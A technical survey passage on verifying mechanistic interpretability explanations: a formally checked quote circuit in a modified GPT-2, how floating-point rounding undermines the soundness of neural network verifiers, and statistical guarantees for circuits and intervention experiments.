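The quote circuit at this point included two attention heads, 7.11 and 9.0. For each head, Somani searched for a short program that decides where to attend using only the tokens' identities and positions. The program replaces the head's query and key matrices but leaves its value and output matrices in place. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had replaced many heads with Python programs written by a language model. They judged the programs by how much their attention overlapped with the real head's, and by average performance. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16%. On question-answering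 tests, however, deleting heads in GPT-2 worked about as well as replacing them with programs until roughly half were gone, so a program can pass an average test because its head hardly matters. Somani accepted a program only if it gave the right decision on all 1,280 prompts in the relevant circuit.

With the programs installed, the full model still made 23 mistakes. Training the whole model further eventually corrected them, but removing both programs then changed none of the decisions, so the model no longer needed them. The same thing had happened in the 8,000-parameter model.

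Somani then froze everything except the programs' value and output matrices. Deleting the programs therefore removes every change made by training and leaves the rest of the model as it was before, so training cannot create a path that bypasses the programs. Adjusting two numbers, one output strength for each program, was enough to correct all 1,280 decisions, but Somani kept a version with retrained matrices because its perplexity was slightly lower.

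A last search over the 1,280 prompts dropped head 9.0 and left three edges:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → logits.

To check a prompt, the verifier first runs the program, which fixes where the head attends. It then finds the sign of every LeakyReLU input in rational arithmetic, which stays exact because the stored weights are fractions, and adding or multiplying fractions gives another fraction. Once the signs are known, the circuit reduces to two exact logits. All four properties passed on the full list in 66.61 seconds. An older encoding that left these steps to the solver took about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt, so the full list would take about a week. The two methods agreed on the eight prompts that Somani checked with both.

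The smallest certified radius was 0.01515, the median 0.0226 and the largest 0.0364, all above the target of 0.01. The smallest radius is about 5% of the typical spread of the entries near the model's output, where a fixed standard deviation of about 0.3 replaced LayerNorm.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a circuit with a similar layout in a model trained with nearly all its weights at zero. Two neurons in that model's first MLP block detect a quotation mark and its type, and a later head copies the type to the end. Each of that circuit's nine edges is a single weight, whereas Somani's three edges connect whole components, and MLP 0 alone has 3,072 neurons and about 4.7 million weights. The proof establishes that MLP 0 supplies the right information, but not how it computes it.

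### Is it still an explanation of GPT-2?

Somani says that the verified object is not the original model, and does not claim that head 7.11 used the program's rule before it was replaced. The argument for building such an object is that language models are engineered, so their designers can choose parts that are easier to verify. In an essay, *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Somani compares this to software, where nobody can prove that a web browser will never crash, but people can prove that particular routines handle memory safely.

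This is a reasonable answer if people go on to use the modified model, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to understand a model that already exists. Evidence connecting the modified model to the original is possible in principle. *Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) provides such evidence for a related method, which trains models until a behaviour fits into a smaller circuit. The condensed circuits were on average about an eighth the size of those found in unaltered models. In 10 of the 11 settings where the comparison was possible, they predicted the original model's mistakes better than circuits of the same size from the original did. This evidence is statistical, and Somani has no equivalent test for the program head. Somani suggests that the method might work on ordinary softmax models, since the verifier never has to encode the frozen rest of the model, but has not tried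 it.

Even for the modified model, the proof shows only that the program P describes the circuit. The circuit's agreement with the full model's decisions on these prompts was measured, not proved. The robustness radius could extend the proof to the full model if the components outside the circuit changed each entry of the final vector by less than 0.015, but they almost certainly contribute far more than that.

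The redundant route is a more serious problem. Before installing any programs, Somani removed heads 7.11 and 9.0 from the model without LayerNorm, and it still got 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions right. Removing the whole circuit selected at that stage left 710 correct, not far above chance, so the redundant route must share some of the circuit's other parts. Such routes are common in language models. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer, another often compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the same effect for individual heads and found that the compensation was usually incomplete.

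Somani replies that the redundancy was there from the start, and that freezing the other parameters proves the later training did not add to it. This establishes where the redundant route came from, but deleting both programs from the finished model still leaves 1,256 correct decisions, so they determine the outcome on only 24 prompts. The verified circuit is sufficient for the task, but the full model doesn't need the circuit's attention head for 98% of the prompts.

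The proof of edge necessity doesn't contradict this, because it concerns the circuit running alone. Deleting any one of the three edges changes the decision on 640 prompts, exactly half the list. This is expected of a chain, because cutting it anywhere stops information about the quotation mark from reaching the output, so the circuit gives the same answer every time. Any chain that answers both kinds of prompt correctly would pass this test.

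### What the proof adds to checking a list

Somani accepts that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to compare decisions, but argues that the verification also provides edge witnesses, invariance, robustness radii, counterexamples and a traceable path from the stored weights to exact arithmetic.

Some of these properties also follow from enumeration. If the circuit matches P on every prompt, and P gives related prompts the same answer, then the circuit is invariant. Running three more circuits, each with one edge deleted, finds the edge witnesses. Exact arithmetic rules out rounding errors in the calculated logits, though it does not prove what the circuit does in floating point on real hardware. Robustness is the only property that no list of runs could establish, since it covers infinitely many vectors around each prompt, but proving it takes just one division per prompt.

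Checking one prompt at a time also makes some of the changes to the model less necessary. When the prompt is fixed, the queries and keys are known numbers that can be multiplied exactly. Interval arithmetic with outward rounding could enclose softmax and LayerNorm very tightly, because the input intervals would have zero width. These methods could probably have proved equivalence on these prompts for a similar circuit in an ordinary GPT-2. The modifications should be more useful when a proof has to cover many prompts at once.

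A solver's search is also more useful when the examples do not cover the whole domain. In a separate experiment, Somani trained a small ReLU network to imitate one of Gao and colleagues' quote circuits, then looked for a program that matched it. One program agreed with every example in the dataset, but the solver found that it was wrong when the input was an exclamation mark, a double quote and another exclamation mark. A program for a bracket-counting circuit passed the same test over its bounded domain. Gao and colleagues had found that the model behind that circuit fails on longer lists because it averages over the whole context, which dilutes the signal from each bracket.

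The three-edge circuit might allow a much broader proof. MLP 0 works on each position separately and, in this circuit, receives only the embedding. If the program attends to a single token, the logits depend only on that token and its position. One check for each kind of opening quote at each of the model's 1,024 positions would then cover every prompt on which the program attends to the right token. The proof would still have to establish which prompts those are. They can't include every prompt, because the solver has already found a short input outside the list on which the claim fails.

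## Rounding error: from the exact network to the network as it runs

Somani's verifier computes the quote circuit in exact fractions, but language models run in floating point, which rounds the result of nearly every operation. If a verifier rounds carelessly, the residual bound it computes may not hold even for the exact network. Exact fractions or outward rounding prevent this. The deployed network also rounds as it runs, so its outputs differ from the ones the theorem describes, and that difference needs a separate bound.

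### How large the errors can get

In the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of x and y produces

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u.

The number u, called the unit roundoff, is 2⁻⁵³ for 64-bit numbers, 2⁻²⁴ (about 0.00000006) for 32-bit numbers and 1/256 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in machine learning. Results too large for the format, or extremely close to zero, need separate treatment.

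A neuron with n inputs adds up n products. Each product goes through at most n roundings, one in the multiplication and up to n − 1 in the additions. The total error therefore satisfies

|fl(w · h) − w · h| ≤ γₙ (|w₁h₁| + … + |wₙhₙ|), where γₙ = nu/(1 − nu).

For n = 768, the width of GPT-2 small, γₙ is about 0.00005 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the error is below 0.005. That is negligible if the result is 50, but not if positive and negative products cancel and leave a result of 0.01.

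If a machine also accumulates the sum in bfloat16, nu is 3 and the formula gives no bound, because its denominator is negative. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) instead uses (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is valid for every n. Here it is about 19, so the error bound is about 19 times the sum of the absolute values, which is too large to be useful. Accelerators can avoid this problem by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the products in 32-bit arithmetic, but storing the result in bfloat16 still introduces error. Near 100, bfloat16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so rounding a logit for storage can change it by up to 0.25.

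These bounds assume that every rounding error is as large as possible and in the same direction. If the errors behave like random numbers with an average of zero, they partly cancel, and their total grows with √n instead of n. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces γₙ with roughly 4u√n, a bound that holds with at least 99.93% probability. For n = 768, it is about seven times smaller than the worst-case bound in 32-bit arithmetic. In bfloat16, the full version of the formula gives a factor of 0.56, while the worst-case formula gives no bound.

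In a layer with 768 outputs, such a bound could fail at any one of them, but replacing the 4 with about 5.4 reduces the risk for the whole layer to 0.1%. A more serious problem is that rounding is not random. The same machine adding the same numbers in the same order makes the same errors, and on some inputs those errors may all have the same sign. A probabilistic bound therefore cannot support a claim about every input in a domain.

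### The order of a sum

Floating-point addition also depends on the order of the terms. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 is not a machine number and rounds to 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives the correct answer, 1.

GPUs split long sums into parts and add the parts in parallel. The split can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and the same GPU can return slightly different results on two runs. The deployed network therefore has a set of possible outputs for each input, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes it. The paper calls a verifier theoretically sound if it bounds the exact network's output, and practically sound if it bounds every output the deployed network can produce.

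Their main results already apply to a sum of known numbers:

- Interval arithmetic with outward rounding encloses the exact sum, whatever order the verifier adds in.
- It also encloses the deployed sum if the machine always adds in one order and the verifier follows that order in the same number format.
- If the machine might use any order, some sums have an order in which the verifier's interval misses a value that the machine can produce.

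The sum above shows how this happens. Suppose the verifier evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 from left to right. No step needs rounding, so it returns [1, 1], which excludes the 0 that a machine gets if it adds the 1 before subtracting. If the verifier had started with 2⁵³ + 1, outward rounding would have given [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 2] and then [0, 2], which contains both 0 and 1.

A verifier could look for the order of addition that gives the smallest deployed result and use that result as the lower bound. But sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, with or without their signs, doesn't always find that order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. More sophisticated verifiers don't avoid this difficulty, because for a sum of constants CROWN reduces to interval arithmetic and zonotopes reduce to slightly wider intervals. None of the verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, was practically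 sound.

Sound bounds for deployed networks are still possible. As Murray points out, the bound with γₙ holds for every order of summation. The sum of three numbers above involves two additions, for which the bound allows an error of about 4, enough to cover the actual error of 1. Outward rounding accounts only for errors in the verifier's own calculation, which may be smaller than those in the network's. An explicit error term avoids this problem, although it is usually much too large.

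### Verifiers that allow for rounding

GPUPoly, a GPU verifier by Müller and colleagues, was an early attempt to cover both kinds of error. It replaces each coefficient in its linear bounds with an interval and rounds outward. It also widens every term of a sum to the next machine number, to allow for different orders of addition. These steps double the memory use and more than double the number of operations. They also rule out standard matrix libraries, so the researchers wrote their own multiplication routine.

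Müller and colleagues probably overstate their result when they say that it covers every rounding mode and every order of execution. Szász and colleagues prove that the same widening technique, as used in a zonotope verifier, can miss possible outputs. A rounding error depends on the size of the running total, which may be far larger than the term being added.

PyRAT, a verifier by Lemesle and colleagues, aims to account only for its own rounding error. Its sound mode rounds outward, so its results hold for the exact network but not necessarily for the deployed one. The mode runs only on CPUs, and users can switch it off for speed.

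#### A separate allowance for the deployed network

Murray builds on a simple way to certify classifiers. Suppose the top class's lead over another class changes by at most L per unit of change in the input. If the lead at x is more than Lε, the top class stays ahead everywhere within distance ε of x. The deployed network has no such L, because rounding can move its output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the exact network's L and subtracts a separate allowance for rounding. The check becomes

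m − Lε − (E₀ + E_ε) > 0,

where m is the lead that the deployed network computes at x, E₀ bounds the rounding error in that lead, and E_ε bounds the error at any other input within ε. The argument has to pass from the computed lead to the exact lead at x, then to the exact lead at the other input, and finally back to the computed lead there, so it pays for rounding twice.

To find these allowances, the method tracks a bound D on the distance between the deployed and exact activations:

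D_next = αD + β.

Here α is slightly larger than the maximum factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, and β bounds the rounding error that the layer adds, which grows with the size of the layer's input. The bound on crosscoder error described earlier has the same form. The method also checks at each layer that no number can become too large for the format.

Before testing the new check, Murray searched for false certificates from an older, formally verified certifier that works in exact fractions. On normally trained 32-bit models, the search found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, it found none for any test image. But when Murray altered the models to make their rounding errors much larger, with little effect on their accuracy, the old certifier issued false certificates for ordinary test images at those standard radii.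 The new check rejected all the false certificates the searches found.

The table compares this check with GPUPoly. It gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier certifies, with and without an allowance for 32-bit rounding.

| Dataset | Lipschitz check, exact network | Lipschitz check, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact network | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
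| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 97.09 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 49.43 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 41.26 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 74.46 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 54.54 | 0.00 |

GPUPoly does badly in 32-bit arithmetic, which it also uses for its own analysis, even though it has to cover a smaller set of perturbations. Murray tried a more lenient version that analyses the network in 64-bit arithmetic and accounts for only part of the 32-bit rounding. That version kept nearly all of its certificates on MNIST, but only 1.3% to 70% on the other datasets. GPUPoly adds a rounding term for every product in its analysis, and these terms compound through the network's width and depth, whereas Murray's method adds a single term to the final lead. In 64-bit arithmetic, neither verifier loses any certificates when rounding is included,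 but in 16-bit arithmetic neither can certify anything.

The 62-class EMNIST model has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 model and loses hardly anything, so the size of the network doesn't explain the poor result on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, whereas the lead needed to cover perturbations grows with ε. The input's length, including the perturbation, is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10 and 35 times ε for the EMNIST model.

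Murray recovers over half of the CIFAR-10 loss with measurements. If f₃₂ and f₆₄ are the same network run in 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, then

|f₃₂(x) − f(x)| ≤ |f₃₂(x) − f₆₄(x)| + |f₆₄(x) − f(x)|.

The first difference on the right can be measured, and the second has a very small worst-case bound. The 64-bit run also gives the actual size of the activations, which tightens the allowance for nearby inputs. Together, these two improvements raise the CIFAR-10 figure from 16.96% to 27.52%.

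Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, assuming some standard facts about matrix norms. The program that issues the certificates, about 2,000 lines of Python, has no formal proof. The theory also assumes that the machine rounds each operation separately. Murray ran the networks on a CPU in a way that met this assumption, but GPU code that fuses several operations may not meet it. The theory covers only nonlinearities that introduce no rounding, such as ReLU. This is a bigger obstacle for transformers, because softmax, GELU and LayerNorm all introduce rounding.

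#### Tolerances for each operation

Yao and colleagues do bound rounding error in softmax and LayerNorm, but their aim is to let a customer check that a cloud provider ran the agreed model, even though different GPUs give slightly different outputs. Their system bounds the error of one operation at a time, taking that operation's inputs as given.

Softmax first subtracts the largest score from each score. If the scores are at most 10 in size, this creates an absolute error of up to 20u. The exponential turns that into a relative error of up to 20u and adds about 2u. The total of 22u is about 0.00013% in 32-bit arithmetic, but about 9% in bfloat16. The sum and the division add further errors.

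These bounds are less rigorous than Murray's. Yao and colleagues drop higher-order terms, rely on the chip maker's stated accuracy for functions such as the exponential, and ignore rounding when calculating the bounds themselves. They also do not carry the bounds from one operation to the next, which they consider impractical for deep models.

An experiment in the same paper shows how loose the combined bounds would be. The researchers searched for small changes to each operation's output that stayed within its worst-case bound but together made the model give a chosen wrong answer. They succeeded in 15% to 59% of attempts on BERT-large, a language model from 2018, depending on how unlikely the chosen answer was. On Qwen3-8B, a more recent model with about 8 billion parameters, they succeeded in 6% to 13%. Even the failed attempts on Qwen3-8B narrowed the gap between the original answer and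 the chosen one by 19 to 21 logits on average. With the √n bounds, failed attempts still narrowed it by 7 to 8 logits. Real rounding errors would hardly ever combine this way, but a proof that relied only on the worst-case bounds would have to allow for it.

The actual errors are far smaller than the worst-case bounds, by a factor of 100 to 1,000 for transformers. When Yao and colleagues ran several models on four kinds of GPU, the outputs of individual operations typically differed by 0.000001 to 0.00001, and the differences did not grow steadily through the network. The system uses thresholds based on these measurements, multiplied by three for safety, to settle disputes that can't be settled with the theoretical bounds. These thresholds are sensible for catching a dishonest provider, but they are estimated from 50 inputs per model rather than proved.

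#### Machine-checked arithmetic

TorchLean, by George and colleagues, makes explicit which arithmetic a theorem is about. A user defines a network once in the proof assistant Lean and can then interpret the definition over real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. The system includes a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, and the researchers proved that the model's basic operations give the exact result, correctly rounded, if nothing overflows. They also proved that interval operations built on the model enclose the exact values.

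The bit-by-bit model is slow. One stage in the design of a small neural controller took about 1,212 seconds with it, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary PyTorch. For 30 robustness questions about MNIST classifiers, the Lean program therefore used fast built-in floating-point numbers, which Lean's proof checker cannot inspect. It proved 6 of the 30 with CROWN bounds and none with IBP. An external α-CROWN program reported 13, but TorchLean accepts such results only after its own checker has replayed them. The checks still guard against programming mistakes, but the rounding of the built-in numbers has to be trusted.

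GPU calculations also remain outside the proofs. TorchLean records as an explicit assumption that each GPU routine matches its formal definition, including the order in which it adds numbers. A theorem about the deployed network therefore depends on a list of conditions that someone must test or prove separately, though listing them is still better than leaving them unstated.

### Does α,β-CROWN round outward?

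The certificates for image circuits depend on α,β-CROWN, and published sources disagree about how it handles floating-point error. Szász and colleagues say that CROWN and its successors handle floating-point errors and correctly bound the exact network. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among tools that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Müller and colleagues say that CROWN-IBP, an earlier verifier from the same family, is not sound under floating point.

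α,β-CROWN's implementation supports Murray's description. It runs on PyTorch, whose standard matrix routines round to the nearest floating-point number. Müller and colleagues had to replace such routines because they cannot round outward. So α,β-CROWN almost certainly doesn't round outward, and its bounds hold only up to a rounding error that nobody has proved small.

Rounding error is unlikely to matter much for the image circuits, because Hadad and colleagues allow errors of 0.1 to 5 in the output and their networks are small. A certificate could be false only if the verifier's bound fell almost exactly on the limit. One could fix this by running the verifier with a slightly smaller error limit than the one in the certificate, but one would also have to prove that the margin is large enough.

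### The arithmetic behind each certificate

The certificates in the previous sections handle rounding differently. For attention heads, the table lists Zhang and colleagues' zonotope method separately from Ataei's method, which uses a numerical solver.

| Certificate | Arithmetic used for the proof | Rounding in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Max-finding model | Floating point, applied to a theorem about real numbers | No allowance |
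| Image circuits | Floating point, in α,β-CROWN | No allowance |
| Attention heads, zonotopes | Numerical, applied to theorems about real numbers | Not part of the soundness argument |
| Attention heads, solver | Floating point, with a correction to the solver's answer | Explicit allowance |
| Quote circuit | Exact fractions, computed from the stored weights | None occurs |

All five are claims about functions on real numbers, so even the last two don't directly apply to a deployed network. Researchers in other fields often state such assumptions in more detail. In the dynamical systems paper, for example, Preciado specifies which steps use exact fractions and which round outward.

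For the max-finding model, rounding probably makes almost no difference. Its vectors have only 32 entries, so γₙ is about 0.000002 in 32-bit arithmetic, while even the near-tie discussed earlier had a lead of about 1.5 logits. The brute-force check of the same model includes rounding errors automatically, because it runs the network on every input. Its result holds for the machine used in the check and the way the model was run.

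For attention heads beyond the first layer, estimating the linearisation error by sampling leaves a much larger gap in the proof than rounding does. There is little point in adding a rigorous rounding term to a bound whose main component is an estimate.

For the quote circuit, Somani compared the exact calculation with PyTorch and found that the logits differed by at most 1.11 × 10⁻⁸. The smallest robustness radius was 0.01515, so rounding of this size could change a decision only if the L1 norm of the difference between the two unembedding vectors were below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, which is implausible for trained vectors with 768 entries. Somani measured only one implementation, however, and a GPU running the circuit at lower precision could differ more.

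Changing the number format can also change the weights. Converting a 32-bit model to bfloat16, for example, can change each weight by up to about 0.4% of its value. A proof that treats the 32-bit weights as exact then does not apply to the converted model, even if all later arithmetic is exact.

### Adding rounding to a residual bound

Let f be the exact network and g the exact explanation, with a residual of at most δ. Suppose that the deployed versions f* and g* differ from them by at most E_f and E_g throughout the domain. Then

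|f*(x) − g*(x)| ≤ δ + E_f + E_g.

If the explanation is a formula or program evaluated exactly, E_g is zero. When the bound is on logits, the explanation and the deployed network agree on the top token wherever the network's highest logit exceeds its second highest by more than 2(δ + E_f + E_g). Without rounding error, this threshold would be 2δ.

In the three-neuron example, the exact residual lies in [0, 0.1]. The network computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, multiplies ReLU(x₂) by 0.1, and then adds the three terms. Adding up the largest possible rounding error at each step gives a bound of about 6.2u for the network and 4u for the circuit. In 32-bit arithmetic, these bounds add up to about 0.0000006, so the deployed residual lies between about −0.0000006 and 0.1000006.

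Bounding the rounding errors of the network and the circuit jointly gives a smaller bound, just as it did for the residual itself. If both begin by adding the first two neurons in the same way, they make identical rounding errors up to that point, which cancel in the difference. The remaining error comes from rounding the third neuron's product and the final addition, and is at most 2.2u, or about 0.00000013. This cancellation depends on the order of operations. Removing components from a large network can change the shapes of its matrices, and the library may then split the sums differently, so that the errors no longer match.

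In such a small network, rounding matters only when the claim has almost no margin, the precision is low, or large intermediate values nearly cancel. For example, a residual of exactly zero may become nonzero when the explanation and the network both run in floating point, and a near-tie between two answers may go either way. In a large language model, even 32-bit rounding is a problem for the proof, because worst-case bounds could add tens of logits to the bound on the residual although the true rounding error is tiny.

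Murray's measurements suggest a way around this for a fixed list of prompts. One could run each prompt in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, measure the difference between the outputs and add the worst-case rounding term for 64-bit arithmetic. The unit roundoff is about 500 million times smaller in 64-bit arithmetic, so even if the worst-case term were 1,000 logits in 32-bit, it would be about 0.000002 logits in 64-bit. The method would need rigorous error bounds for softmax and LayerNorm, and each measurement would apply only to the machine and order of operations that produced it. It also doesn't extend directly to a ball of inputs, because nobody can measure the difference at every point in the ball.

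## Statistical guarantees for circuits and interventions

Measuring the residual at randomly chosen inputs requires only running the network and its explanation. Statistical methods can turn these measurements into guarantees that hold with a stated probability for models of any size, but they cover only averages and frequencies.

### What 10,000 samples can show

Suppose each test gives a score between 0 and 1, for instance 1 if a circuit and the model disagree on a prompt and 0 if they agree. Let θ be the true average score over the distribution that the prompts come from, and θ̂ the average over n independent samples. Hoeffding's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

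|θ̂ − θ| ≤ √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.0136. If the circuit disagrees with the model on 3% of the sampled prompts, the true rate is between about 1.6% and 4.4%, at 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many samples.

If n tests find no failures, a tighter bound is available. A failure rate of p would give this result with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So 10,000 tests without a failure show, again at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 0.0003.

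Neither result excludes a rare large residual. A circuit that fails on one prompt in 10,000 still has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 random tests. The tests only count failures, so a failure can be of any size. Bounding the average residual with Hoeffding's inequality requires knowing the residual's range beforehand, and a range of 0 to 100 logits widens the margin from 0.0136 to 1.36. Both results also hold only for the sampled distribution. Someone who chooses prompts to break the circuit can find the same failure every time. Hadad and colleagues' certificates rule out such failures within the balls they cover.

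### Intervention effects measured while the experiment runs

Hoeffding's inequality requires a sample size fixed in advance, but researchers often look at the results after a few hundred prompts and stop if they seem good enough. Each look gives the interval another chance to miss the true value, so the overall confidence falls below 95%. A confidence sequence avoids this problem because it is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with the stated probability, so researchers can stop at any time (Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues, 2021, *Time-uniform central limit theory with applications to anytime-valid causal inference*).

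*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) developed formal tests for claims about circuits. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adds confidence sequences for experiments that change a model's activations. The user specifies a distribution of inputs, a distribution of interventions and a score between 0 and 1, and the method bounds the average score.

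The simplest version gives the n-th look an error probability of 6δ/(π²n²), which adds up to δ over all n. After 10,000 samples, the margin is 0.034 instead of 0.0136. A second version, based on betting, does much better when the scores vary little. For each candidate value m of the true average, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. A score of Y multiplies the gambler's money by

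1 + λ(Y − m),

where the gambler chooses the stake λ, between −½ and ½, before seeing Y. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out every m at which the gambler reaches $20. Suppose the scores count disagreements and are all 0 so far. Against m = 0.1, a stake of −½ multiplies the money by 1.05 each time and passes $20 after 62 tests. Asiaee's program, which has to learn the stake as it goes, took 64 tests to certify that an unmodified network agrees with itself at least 90% of the time. The simpler version took 889.

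The first experiment used a handwritten-digit classifier whose second hidden layer has 512 neurons. Asiaee made smaller versions of this layer and tested whether they respond to interventions as the original does. Each test runs both networks on one image, replaces some neurons' values with those they have on a second image, and compares the networks' answers. Each neuron in the smaller layer has a probability p of having its value replaced.

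| How the layer shrinks to 256 neurons | Agreement, p = 0.5 | Agreement, p = 0.1 | Tests to certify 90% at p = 0.1: simple version | Betting version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the neurons that vary least | 68.9% | 99.0% | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merge neurons | 55.9% | 98.4% | 1,219 | 93 |
| Remove random neurons | 52.1% | 95.4% | 3,549 | 249 |

All three methods easily pass the 90% threshold with mild swaps, but none comes close with severe swaps. The statistics can't be used to determine which value of p is the right test of an explanation, or to detect a faulty experiment. A fourth method, which sets neurons to zero, agreed with the original only about 10% of the time even when it kept 384 neurons, no better than guessing among ten digits. Removing the same number at random gave 98.8% agreement at p = 0.1, so the fourth method's result looks like a programming error.

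The second experiment again used indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Asiaee ran the model on a corrupted prompt, replaced the activations of a circuit's heads with those from the original prompt, and measured how much of the lost logit difference this recovered. Circuits of 3 to 13 heads recovered 96% to 97% on average. The betting version certified a recovery of at least 95% after 357 prompts for the 13-head circuit and 840 for the 3-head one, while the simple version could not do so within 2,000.

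An average recovery of 95% still allows a complete failure on one prompt in 20. Asiaee also limits each score to between 0 and 1, so a patch that overshoots the original logit difference counts as perfect. Because the patch copies the heads' outputs, a high score shows that these heads carry the answer, but not how the model computed it.

Researchers can also adapt the experiment as it runs by trying more interventions like those that have already failed. This would normally bias the average score. To correct for this, Asiaee weights each score by the intervention's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the adapted one. A fixed share of the interventions still comes from the original distribution, which keeps the weights from growing too large.

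The correction keeps the result valid, but the adaptive sampler, which learned from earlier failures, needed more tests than ordinary sampling. Showing that a poor version of the network agrees less than 70% of the time took a median of 88 tests with ordinary sampling and 118 with the adaptive sampler. Certifying a good version took 1,217 and 3,800 tests, respectively. The intervals remained reliable when Asiaee checked them every ten samples and stopped as soon as they excluded a chosen value. In 500 such runs, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time.

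Choosing the best result from many candidates needs a separate correction. If someone tests all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and reports the best one, the simplest correction is to divide δ by 144. With 10,000 samples per head, fixed in advance, this widens the margin from 0.0136 to 0.021.

### Whether another dataset would give the same circuit

These bounds take the circuit as given, but a discovery algorithm found it using a particular set of examples. In vision transformers, Žukowska et al. found that most connections from attention heads appeared in fewer than half of repeated runs, although larger datasets gave more consistent circuits.

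In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to make the choice of components more stable. They run the discovery algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the dataset, each made by deleting each example with probability q. The final circuit keeps a component only if the true share of runs that select it, over all possible subsets, exceeds a threshold τ. Because this share is estimated from 1,000 subsets, the guarantee is statistical, with 99.9% confidence.

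The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. An edit affects a run only if the edited example survives the random deletion. All r edited examples disappear with probability qʳ, so r edits can change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − qʳ. A component with a share above τ therefore keeps its majority if τ − (1 − qʳ) is at least ½, or equivalently if

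r ≤ ln(1.5 − τ)/ln q.

For image classifiers, the researchers used q = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. At worst, one edit lowers a share of 0.95 to 0.55 and two edits lower it to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one edit.

According to the paper's theorem, the method would make the same decision about the component on the edited dataset, but the proof shows only that the majority stays the same. Suppose the discovery algorithm includes a certain neuron unless one particular image is in the data. Without that image, the neuron gets every vote. Adding the image lowers its share to 60%, which is still a majority but below the threshold, so this single edit removes the neuron from the certified circuit.

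The table compares certified circuits with circuits from one ordinary run, each at the size where it was most accurate. Size is the share of channels kept in ResNet-101, an image classifier, or the share of the 32,491 connections kept in GPT-2 small. The image datasets had 50 examples per class, and the language datasets had 100 prompts per task.

| Model and test | Ordinary: size, accuracy | Certified: size, accuracy | Edits covered |
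|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ordinary photographs | 70.0%, 83% | 33.6%, 95% | 1 |
| ResNet-101, photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 40.0%, 60% | 34.2%, 94% | 1 |
| ResNet-101, objects in unusual settings | 40.0%, 73% | 26.9%, 93% | 1 |
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 30.0%, 100% | 12.9%, 100% | 9 |
| GPT-2, indirect objects, longer prompts | 20.0%, 100% | 12.5%, 100% | 42 |
| GPT-2, completing a year with a later one | 4.0%, 100% | 1.0%, 100% | 50 |

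On language prompts with added distractions, the certified circuits scored 91% to 100% and covered 8 to 59 edits. But on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, certification changed the best accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

High accuracy on images is also poor evidence that a circuit explains the network. The researchers tested each image circuit only on images of the one class it was for, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. On the photographs chosen to fool classifiers, the full network is right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits must disagree with the network on at least 87% of these images.

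The large edit counts for GPT-2 come from deleting nearly all the prompts. At q = 0.99, a subset drawn from 100 prompts contains one prompt on average, and 37% of the subsets are empty. If an empty subset produced an empty circuit, no component could get more than 63% of the votes, which is below the lowest threshold used, 85%. So either the certified components get some of their votes from runs with no data, or the program replaces the empty subsets, which the proof doesn't allow for.

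The method tests whether a component would keep its majority in circuit discovery if someone changed a few examples. It does not bound the difference between the circuit and the model. An algorithm that returned the same circuit for any data would be perfectly stable, even if that circuit differed greatly from the model.

### Estimating averages from the weights

The methods so far all run the network many times. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, wants to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights instead. In 2025, it refocused its research on outperforming random sampling, as it explained in *Competing with sampling*.

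Heuristic estimators give a best guess without proving that the guess is close for the network in question. A worst-case bound has to assume that unexplained terms combine as harmfully as possible, which is why structureless error compounded in the max-finding proofs. A heuristic estimator treats these terms as independent noise unless there is a known reason not to.

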